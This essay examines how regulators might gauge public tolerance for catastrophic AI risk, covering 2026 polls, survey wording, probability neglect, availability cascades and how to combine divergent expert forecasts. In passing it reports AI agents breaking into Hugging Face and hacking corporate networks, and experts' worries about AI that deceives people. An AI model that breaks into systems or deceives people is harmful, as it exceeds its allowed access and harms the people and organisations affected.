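One way to get this average is to assume that four catastrophes in five kill a tenth of humanity and the fifth kills everyone. Noetel also gives a higher figure of 30,000 times the risk of aviation, based on the views of AI experts. Combined with the 12% probability, that implies an average of about 2.8 billion deaths. The two averages are close enough to suggest that he made similar assumptions for both, though this is a reconstruction.

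Dividing by 75 makes one possible disaster look like a steady annual toll. On the lower estimate, there is a 2% chance that more than a quarter of humanity dies by 2100 and a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens. There would probably be no year in which 600,000 people die. The 600,000 figure is also a forecast multiplied by an assumed death toll, unlike the 150, which is a count.

The gap also depends on whether one compares total deaths or each person's risk. For a population of eight billion, 600,000 deaths a year is a yearly risk of about one in 13,000 per person. Noetel puts the risk of dying at one in 30 million per flight, so a person would have to take about 2,250 flights a year, or six a day, to run the same risk. For someone who flies twice a year, AI would be about 1,100 times as dangerous as flying. That gap would still be large if the forecasters had overestimated the risk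 tenfold.

The public's wish for aviation-level safety may be hard to turn into a regulatory limit. To bring expected deaths from AI down to 150 a year, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills 2.25 billion people would have to fall from one in 50 to one in 200,000. Yet only half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, which is 2,000 times as high as one in 200,000. If the other half accepted it, and the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation-level safety and also accepted the 1% risk.

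These people may have been willing to take more risk in return for a longer life and a stable climate. Or they may have taken "as safe as aviation" to mean "very safe", without any number in mind. A regulator should therefore ask people about the one in 200,000 figure before writing it into a rule.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters found widespread worry about AI after the break-in at Hugging Face and the industry's own calls for slower development. In each of six countries polled by Politico, more than half of adults saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to topontiki.gr's Greek report *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that one in three Americans saw a "high risk" of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that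 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

About eight in ten Americans also wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives more results from the same survey. The table paraphrases the pollsters' questions about the pace of development and about competing goals, as the news reports describe them.

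| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Questions and answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Over 2,000 adults in each of the US, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain | Pause AI, which is advanced enough, to reduce risks: 45% (Germany) to 51% (UK). Continue, for significant benefits: 30–40% | topontiki.gr |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | Stop AI completely: very few. Slow down: the general preference. The US must develop AI faster than China: most agree | CBS News |
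| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults, online | More important to develop AI safely and responsibly: 73%. More important to stay ahead of the world: 23%. Slowing down would be good: 55%. Bad: 13% | The Straits Times |
| AP-NORC | September | US adults | AI is developing too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slow: 8%. Promoting innovation is highly important: about half. Competing with China: slightly fewer | Los Angeles Times |
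| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults, with some questions put to half of them | AI is bad for society: 57%. Good for me personally: 50%. Government does too little to regulate AI: about two-thirds | The Pulse of NH |

None of these questions gives a probability of catastrophe and asks whether people would accept it. Public First mentioned both risks and benefits, but respondents had to imagine how large each was.

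The polls also provide good evidence that the public doesn't simply want AI to stop. Americans in the CBS poll expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI and thought the country needed it to compete. Many people in the ABC poll evidently thought AI was bad for society but good for themselves. Nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters in the Politico poll said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. But in several of the six countries, more people accepted than rejected falling behind for the sake of safety.

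Americans' answers about competition in the CBS and Reuters polls seem opposite because the questions were different. Someone can consistently tell CBS that the US must develop AI faster than China and tell Reuters that safety matters more than staying ahead. Reuters improved on CBS by making people choose, but its question used the attractive phrase "safely and responsibly" and named no downside beyond losing the lead. More people might choose the lead if the alternative were a slightly smaller risk and a five-year Chinese advantage.

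The answers about stopping AI are harder to compare. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of the 2,064 Americans in the Politico survey wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. The survey didn't offer slower development as an option, so people who wanted that may have chosen the pause, whereas in the CBS poll they could answer "slow down".

### How the question changes the answer

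Most of the apparent difference in alarm between Politico's and ABC's US polls comes from which levels of risk each headline figure includes. Politico's figure is the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, while ABC's is the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought destruction almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, it falls to 37%, close to ABC's figure.

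A middle option in a survey attracts people who might lean one way if they had to choose. Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic organisation, surveyed 2,010 Australians in January (Minderoo, 2026). They preferred "balanced" regulation, but when the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules. An official could cite the same survey to support either moderate or strict regulation.

Even mentioning AI can change the result. Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated that 9% of the population would mention AI. When the polling company YouGov included AI in a list in 2023, about 17% picked it. The surveys took place a year apart, but the share naming climate change fell from 58% without a list to 38% with one, which suggests that the list itself affected the answers. Elsey and Moss suggest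 that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may fear looking silly if they bring it up.

Small probabilities are harder to measure, because ordinary words can't express them precisely. Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, asked 1,413 people whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 75% said no. Many of them probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about, which could be one in a hundred or one in a billion, rather than zero. In an earlier wave of the Queensland survey, described in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about one in three thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 50 years. The wording probably accounts for some of the difference, as well as the longer period, because it would be odd for more people to think extinction moderately likely than to think it possible at all.

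Asking for a number avoids these words but creates other problems. In the American survey with a median of 15%, the most common single answer was about 1%, which may be a careful estimate or a way of saying "very unlikely". A journalist could truthfully report either number as the typical view. Offering ranges makes the question easier to answer, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used a range as wide as 40–60%. If the lowest range were also 20 points wide, people who put the risk at 1% would choose the same answer as people who put it at 15%.

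A question can also leave out what people would have to give up. The Queensland researchers said they didn't know whether clearer trade-offs would have changed the answers to their earlier survey. Their 2025 questions made the trade-offs clearer by naming a delay or a benefit. Still, someone who favours a ten-year delay may not think of the patients AI could have helped in the meantime, or may assume that every country would wait. If China carried on, the risk might not fall to 0.5%.

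### Paired choices and split samples

In a paired choice, people compare two complete options that each have a cost. For example, a pollster could describe a model that would cure several cancers (the numbers here and below are invented):

- The developer releases it now, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.
- The developer releases it in five years, with a 0.1% chance of the same catastrophe.

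If a respondent chooses to wait rather than accept a 1% risk now, the pollster raises the risk of the later release to 0.5%, then to 0.8%, until she prefers to have the model now. If she would wait at 0.5% but not at 0.8%, the smallest reduction in risk for which she would accept a five-year delay is between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points.

Because both options end with a release, the respondent's answers show how she trades time against safety, but not how much risk she will tolerate. Asking her to choose between releasing the model and never releasing it, which would mean losing its benefits, would show whether she accepts the risk. The description must also give the baseline risk without the model, or each respondent will assume her own.

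People often anchor on the first number they see. To check for this, the pollster can randomly split the sample in two, then start one half at a risk of one in ten and work down, and start the other at one in a million and work up. If the first half ends with much higher tolerances, the starting point has influenced the answers. Stating every risk with the same denominator, such as 1,000 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000, may help people compare them.

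A split sample can also show whether people respond to the probability at all. Each person sees only one version of the question, so nobody can adjust an answer just to look consistent. Suppose a pollster assigns 4,000 people at random to eight groups of 500 and asks each group whether it would allow a model with a certain risk and benefit:

| Chance of catastrophe | Would allow it for new cancer cures | Would allow it for a better office assistant |
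|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 52% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 66% | 45% |
| 0.001% | 75% | 58% |

A regulator who wanted majority support could set the limit at 0.01% for the medical model and 0.001% for the office assistant. The 52% support for the medical model at a risk of 0.1% is also a majority, but with 500 people per group the margin of error is about four points, so true support could be below half. The public in this example has no single risk tolerance for AI, and a pollster who left out the benefit would have missed the tenfold difference between the two limits.

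If support for the medical model had risen only from 38% to 41% as the risk fell a thousandfold, the regulator could not have derived a limit. People might have been reacting to the word "catastrophe" and ignoring the number, or objecting to any such risk on principle.

Social scientists already use similar experiments to study less alarming uses of AI. *AI Adoption in Australia*, a study by the Australian National University and Google, used short fictional scenarios and found that people considered content less acceptable the more of it AI had produced. The same technique would work for catastrophic risk if the scenarios varied the probability of catastrophe instead.

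Asking people for their reasons also helps. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) described to respondents a future in which people use AI to resolve legal conflicts. Respondents rated how severe and how plausible the situation was, said whether they accepted the risk, and explained the trade-offs behind their answer. Only 51 found the scenario implausible. More people might find a scenario about losing control of AI implausible, and someone who thinks it is science fiction may accept a 1% risk because she doesn't believe the figure. A pollster who asked about plausibility could analyse her answer separately.

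People's reasons matter most when they refuse at every level of risk, like the 25% in the example who would not allow the cancer model even at a risk of 0.001%. One of them may think that no medical benefit could justify any chance of mass death. Another may object to a private company taking the risk, in which case a lower limit would not satisfy her, but she would accept a risk of 0.1% if an elected government had approved the release.

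## How to tell when public fear rests on a factual error

Someone who rejects an AI model however low its risk may be expressing a value or ignoring the probability. In a conversation, a regulator could correct her facts and see whether she changed her mind. No one can do that with a whole country, so regulators need to know which errors can underlie public fear and how to detect them in polls and experiments.

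Cass Sunstein, who wants experts shielded from public alarm, describes two ways that alarm goes wrong. In probability neglect, a person reacts to how bad an outcome is and gives too little weight to how likely it is. In an availability cascade, a belief spreads through a group because it seems more plausible the more often people voice it.

### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. He randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups faced a risk of one in a million, and two faced one in 100,000. At each level, one group read only that the arsenic could cause cancer, while the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The students chose from seven amounts: $0, $25,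 $50, $100, $200, $400, and $800 or more.

People who paid in proportion to the risk would pay ten times as much to remove the larger one. Sunstein expected every group to fall short of that, and the groups with the gruesome description to fall furthest short. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, repeated the experiment with 67 law students at Harvard. These are the average payments:

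| Description and risk | Chicago | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $59 |
| Plain, 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |
| Gruesome, 1 in 1,000,000 | $133 | $212 |
| Gruesome, 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

With the plain description, the larger risk multiplied the average payment by 2.7 in Chicago and 4.1 at Harvard, but with the gruesome one, by only 1.8 and 1.2. These answers are hard to defend because, at the Chicago averages, a million people facing the smaller risk would together pay $133 million to prevent one gruesome cancer, while 100,000 people facing the larger risk would pay only $24 million to prevent one.

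However, the evidence that the gruesome description caused the neglect is fairly weak. In Chicago the contrast between the two descriptions was not statistically significant. At Harvard it was, but one group had only 13 students. The list of amounts may also have exaggerated the effect, because its top option was "$800 or more" and a tenfold rise in the Harvard average of $212 would have passed $2,000.

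The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested a much wider range of probabilities in a different experiment. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary study that carried some chance of a bad outcome. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

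Zeckhauser and Sunstein tried a version with real money. They asked the Harvard class how much they would demand to accept a shock, and promised to go through with the shock for anyone who asked for less than a preset price. For a shock that day, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. For a shock a year later, it was $100 if certain and $50 at 1%. The groups were again small, and a few enormous demands distorted the averages, but the gap should have been clearer if students had given much weight to a hundredfold difference in probability.

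People also struggle with small probabilities that don't frighten them. Sunstein cites a study in which people were willing to pay, on average, the same insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of the risks, and few people know what one in a million means without something to compare it with. If a poll finds that people ignore the difference between two tiny risks of an AI catastrophe, fear may not be the reason.

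Some apparent neglect may also express a value. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which outrages people, with reactions to radon, which doesn't. Outrage affected people's responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Sunstein treats this as irrational, but people may reasonably be stricter about a risk that a company imposes on them, so their greater willingness to act against nuclear waste could be sound. They also saw nuclear waste as a greater threat than radon when the stated risk was identical, which looks more like a mistake.

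### How an availability cascade builds

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They then explain how other people can supply the examples:

1. A striking event gets people talking about a danger.
2. People who know little about it take their beliefs from others who seem convinced. A teacher who hears several colleagues say that AI is out of control may assume that they know something she doesn't.
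3. Other people keep their doubts to themselves, or pretend to agree, because they want approval. A politician who thinks the danger is small may call for action so as not to look careless.
4. Each person who speaks up gives the next one another reason to believe or conform, and makes the danger easier to bring to mind.

Activists, journalists, companies and officials can exploit this process by choosing which events to publicise and how to interpret them. Kuran and Sunstein call those who do this "availability entrepreneurs".

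A cascade may reveal little about what people think. In an invented example, ten people attend a town meeting about AI. One will call for a ban whatever the others do, another will join in once one person has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up calling for a ban. If the person who needed one speaker had needed two, only the first person would have spoken. The two meetings would look very different to a reporter, although the people in them are almost identical. This is a good reason to trust a poll in which people answer separately and in private more than a public meeting, though privacy doesn't remove beliefs that people have already picked up from one another.

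Joining a cascade can be sensible, because someone without information often does well to follow people who seem to have it. Cascades can also spread true beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and they accept that campaigns often draw attention to problems the public has ignored for too long. Evidence that a belief spread through a cascade therefore doesn't show that it is false.

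### Love Canal and Alar

Kuran and Sunstein present Love Canal and Alar as costly errors. Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s, news reports linked the dump to illness among residents. The local health department publicised controlled studies that found little evidence of harm. Zeckhauser and Sunstein recount that the residents' leader, Lois Gibbs, wrote that the numbers "had no meaning". One mother burst into tears when she saw them and took them as proof that the dump had made her children sick. The alarm helped produce a national programme to clean up abandoned waste sites.

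In 1989 a publicity campaign linked Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, to cancer in children. The Environmental Protection Agency stressed that the probability was low, but this did little to calm the public. Parents could easily picture a child falling ill from eating an apple.

Critics of these accounts deny that the dangers were trivial. Chemicals from the dump did seep into homes at Love Canal, and a study of a small neighbourhood can easily miss a real increase in a rare disease. The agency considered a breakdown product of Alar a probable cause of cancer, and had begun moving to ban Alar's use on food before the scare. If the critics are right, people who ignored the official reassurance were less mistaken than Kuran and Sunstein suggest. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also say they are not judging what the government should have done in either case.

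### The case against acting on fear of AI

Few outcomes are as frightening as human extinction, and for decades films have shown people what an AI takeover would look like. If the thought of a harmless electric shock can make people overlook the difference between a 1% and a 99% chance of receiving it, the thought of everyone dying could easily make them overlook the difference between a 1% chance and one in a million. Most people can't judge the technical arguments for themselves, so they have to rely on others.

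All the conditions that start a cascade were present in 2026. The triggering event came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the public heard further reports of AI agents hacking corporate networks. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading companies called for slower development. Members of Congress were about to face midterm elections in which AI was a major issue.

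A law passed in such a mood can also do lasting damage. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission expected the radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. According to Zeckhauser and Sunstein, the public reaction still kept new nuclear plants from being built in the United States for 30 years, and air pollution from the replacement coal and oil plants surely harmed far more people. Construction costs for nuclear plants were already rising, so fear may not have been the only cause. But if fear of AI blocked medical advances for 30 years, it could do much more harm than a single bad rule about waste.

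The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, which is quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how society assesses extreme risks. The editorial called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to discuss AI's actual risks instead.

### Whether the charge fits AI

Probability neglect leads to overreaction only when the probability is small, and several experts' estimates of AI risk are not small. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. A voter who is alarmed by a 5% chance of extinction is not neglecting the probability. She would be neglecting it if she reacted to 5% as if it were one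 in a million, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein agree that people who neglect probabilities will do too little about likely dangers.

Someone who thinks the true chance is one in a million can still accuse the public of overreacting. But that dispute is about whose estimate is right, and research on law students' fear can't settle it.

Sunstein also makes an exception for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability, where he thinks people might do well to focus on the worst case. AI catastrophe may well be such a danger. But this doesn't justify every precaution, because delaying AI has a worst case too, such as a pandemic that a more advanced model would have stopped.

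Both mechanisms can make people too calm as well as too frightened. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. They apparently treated the risk as zero, but it adds up to 1% over 40,000 trips. Small risks from many AI releases add up in the same way.

"Unavailability bias" is Zeckhauser and Sunstein's term for the tendency to underestimate a danger when no example comes to mind. People on flood plains, for instance, are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, and films about one may not make up for that, because they also make the idea seem like fiction.

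Campaigners can also use cascades to reassure people. In one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, companies publicise a few enormous court awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. An AI company could publicise the case of one child whose rare disease its model had diagnosed, without mentioning any probabilities. Social pressure can have the same effect. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and a supporter who is worried about extinction may prefer not to tell his friends. The outlet also describes an ABC poll in which 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats, though party loyalty is only one possible reason for the gap.

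### Looking for a cascade in the polls

A cascade in the summer of 2026 should have visibly raised concern. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that roughly the same share held this view in August 2025, almost a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

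News outlets published a lower figure in 2025. Government Technology gives 58%, but that figure covers all adults and the 62% covers only registered voters, so calculating a four-point rise from them would compare different groups. Ipsos (2025) asked the 4,446 adults in the earlier poll whether they were registered to vote, so Reuters could compare registered voters in both polls, and its wording indicates that it did.

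"Roughly the same" could still include a small increase. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll of similar size (Ipsos, 2026) had a margin of error of 1.7 points for registered voters. If the August 2025 and October 2026 polls were about as precise, a change of less than about 2.4 points between them could easily be chance.

Concern was also high long before the incidents. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) describes a May 2023 poll in which 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. The polls were worded differently, so the one-point gap between them is not meaningful, but concern clearly did not jump from a small minority to a majority in 2026.

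These figures are evidence against a sudden cascade, but they don't rule one out. ChatGPT's release and the warnings that followed may have started a cascade that was mostly over by May 2023. The question also measures only whether people think a disaster could happen, not how likely they think it is, so a voter whose estimate rose from 1% to 20% over the summer would have said yes both times.

Answers to other questions changed more, though not by much. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so this rise could also be due to chance. If it was real, it was small given that 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown.

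People also seem to distinguish between the dangers. In October's ABC poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. A general panic would probably have pushed the answers closer together. The availability heuristic predicts that people will worry most about what they have just seen in the news, but here the news was also good evidence, because AI agents had hacked secure systems.

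### What messages about extinction do

Extinction seems to be a poor theme for campaigners, which suggests that fear of it does not spread easily. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

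The test measured which messages might move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, not what they believed. Someone may think extinction is quite likely and still feel that a petition about her child's chatbot would achieve more. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked theme could worry people a great deal.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who campaign for stronger rules on AI, openly recommend using stories of harm that has already happened, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. They acknowledge that such stories can make these deaths seem more common than they are, an effect that availability entrepreneurs rely on. A regulator should therefore watch for cascades about children and jobs at least as closely as for cascades about extinction. Public pressure that starts with a chatbot's effect on one teenager may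 end in support for a law about catastrophic risk, and that support would be weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk people will tolerate.

News stories can still make people more worried about catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, and participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms in any case.

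The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present dangers therefore looks weak, at least for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the finding doesn't settle whether such talk distracts governments and funders. The experiments also show that headlines can shift concern about catastrophe, as a cascade would require, but they can't show whether the people who became more worried had learned something true or had merely been frightened.

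### Four checks for a regulator

**Does concern change with the probability?** The split-sample experiment described earlier, in which different groups see different risks, can test this. Concern needn't change in exact proportion, since it didn't even among the students who read the plain description of cancer. A fairer test is to repeat the experiment with a duller danger of similar size, such as a financial loss, and see whether people respond much less to the probability of an AI catastrophe than to the probability of that loss. Some participants should also see several risks alongside familiar ones. In Sandman's experiments, comparisons with normal levels of risk cut the effect of outrage from the equivalent of a 4,000-fold difference in risk to about 2,000-fold.

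A pollster can test whether a fear survives balanced information by giving one group the best arguments from experts on both sides, giving another group nothing, and comparing their answers. If concern falls sharply, much of it probably rested on ignorance. A rise is harder to interpret. In an experiment by Kip Viscusi, people who heard conflicting reports from government and industry gave more weight to the alarming report, whichever source it came from. Sunstein cites evidence that merely discussing a tiny risk can increase people's concern, even when most of the discussion is reassuring. The pollster should therefore ask what people learned, because someone who is more worried after discovering that no agency has to approve a new model is responding to a fact.

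**Does the fear persist after the coverage fades?** More people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then the number falls steadily as memories fade. Concern about AI could fall in the same way if several months passed without a hacking incident. That would suggest that news coverage had been keeping concern high, but it wouldn't show which level was right, since earthquakes don't become much less dangerous when people stop thinking about them. Lasting concern wouldn't prove people right either, because Kuran and Sunstein warn that a mistaken belief can survive indefinitely. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking the same questions in quiet months and just after an incident, and by not basing a permanent limit on the post-incident answers alone.

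**Does the fear persist when people see what they would give up?** Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would lose by ignoring it. He cites a study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and time than other people for a small reduction in the risk of an air disaster, presumably because they would have to queue at every airport. For AI, the loss might be a cure delayed by five years or a lead lost to China. Concern about AI has held up fairly well so far. Most of the Australians in the Queensland survey would still support a ten-year delay, and the Americans polled by CBS News wanted slower development even though they expected medical breakthroughs. But people in these surveys didn't have to give up anything of their own, as the frequent flyers would. A pollster could test this better by describing the delayed cure to people who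 have the disease, and should then tell people who oppose any delay what they would lose in a catastrophe.

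## What to do when experts disagree

A regulator can correct the public's mistakes about AI only if experts have a definite answer to replace them with. But experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from zero to certainty, so a regulator can't decide whether to approve a model just by following the experts.

### How far apart the estimates are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, describes an attempt to bring experts closer to agreement. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 specialists in AI risk and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The specialists considered 24 types of risk and, for each one they knew about, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic",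 meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

On average, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. With practical and affordable precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. These percentages can't be added together, because a single disaster could count under several risks.

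The averages don't show how much the specialists disagreed. After three rounds, the specialists still differed sharply over how much probability to assign to the catastrophic level, more than over any other part of the severity scale.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%. *Large language models put existential risk from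 artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, partly because they asked about something else:

| Who answered | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in AI risk (Delphi study) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | Five years | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with precautions |
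| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting tournament participants | About 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |

An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe only in the Delphi study. A regulator whose legal limit concerns mass death therefore can't compare that limit with the 21.5%.

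Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Specialists also disagree about what AI will be able to do, which is closer to their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey by the same institute about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

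People who have worked for the same leading developer also disagree. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, while Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, put it at about 50%.

A regulator could ask experts what to do instead of asking them for numbers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But such an answer, like the public's support for a pause, reflects both how large respondents think the risk is and how much risk they would accept.

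### Whether the surveys ask the right people the right question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which recruited people through major AI conferences and journals, was badly designed. The paper objects that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, that the survey treated AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

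A survey of AI researchers in the summer of 2024, based on 4,260 responses, included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. On another question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

These results don't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person's biggest worry may not be the worst thing she thinks could happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already affecting elections in her country. The 3% figure shows that most researchers have other priorities, not that they think extinction is unlikely.

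The complaint about recruitment applies to both surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues also used research papers to find people to survey, and their response rate was 7.6%, compared with about 10% for AI Impacts. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had already answered earlier criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2023 survey, describes steps to reduce bias and checks on who took part. These checks can show whether some groups of researchers were more willing to answer than others, but not whether any of them can predict a catastrophe.

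The criticism about expertise is harder to answer. Whether a rogue AI system could kill most of humanity depends partly on how viruses spread, how armies guard their weapons and how quickly governments react. Someone who designs image-recognition software may know no more about these subjects than a well-read teacher. The Delphi panel included policy and governance specialists, which partly meets the objection. But some of its members had put themselves forward, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* concedes that such people may be unusually worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may instead attract people who are optimistic about their field. A regulator who doesn't know which bias is stronger can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

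The critics are also right that wording affects forecasts. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave it a 50% chance by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team is not sure why the gap is so large. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years, a regulator should not treat the difference between a 10% and a 15% chance of extinction as meaningful.

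The surveys are still good evidence that many people who know AI well take the possibility of extinction seriously, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of its probability.

### How the choice of average can decide the case

Suppose a regulator gives three experts the same precise definition of "catastrophe" and asks how likely a new model is to cause one. They answer 0.1%, 5% and 30%, and the regulator's risk tolerance is 4%. These numbers are all invented, and the tolerance is far higher than most people would want.

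The mean is the sum of the three answers divided by three, and the median is the middle answer. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the three experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.053 and 0.429. The cube root of their product is about 0.028, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.7%.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Decision at a tolerance of 4% |
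|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.7% | Refuse |
| Median | 5% | Refuse |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.7% | Release |

Each rule has a respectable justification. The mean is right if exactly one expert has the correct theory of AI and each is equally likely to be that expert, since the regulator then faces a one in three chance of a 30% risk. The median protects the decision from a single extreme answer. The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence more consistently. If an incident doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles their geometric mean, so the regulator gets the same result by averaging before or after the experts update. The order does affect the mean, since averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 20.9%, while averaging the experts' updated answers gives 18.6%.

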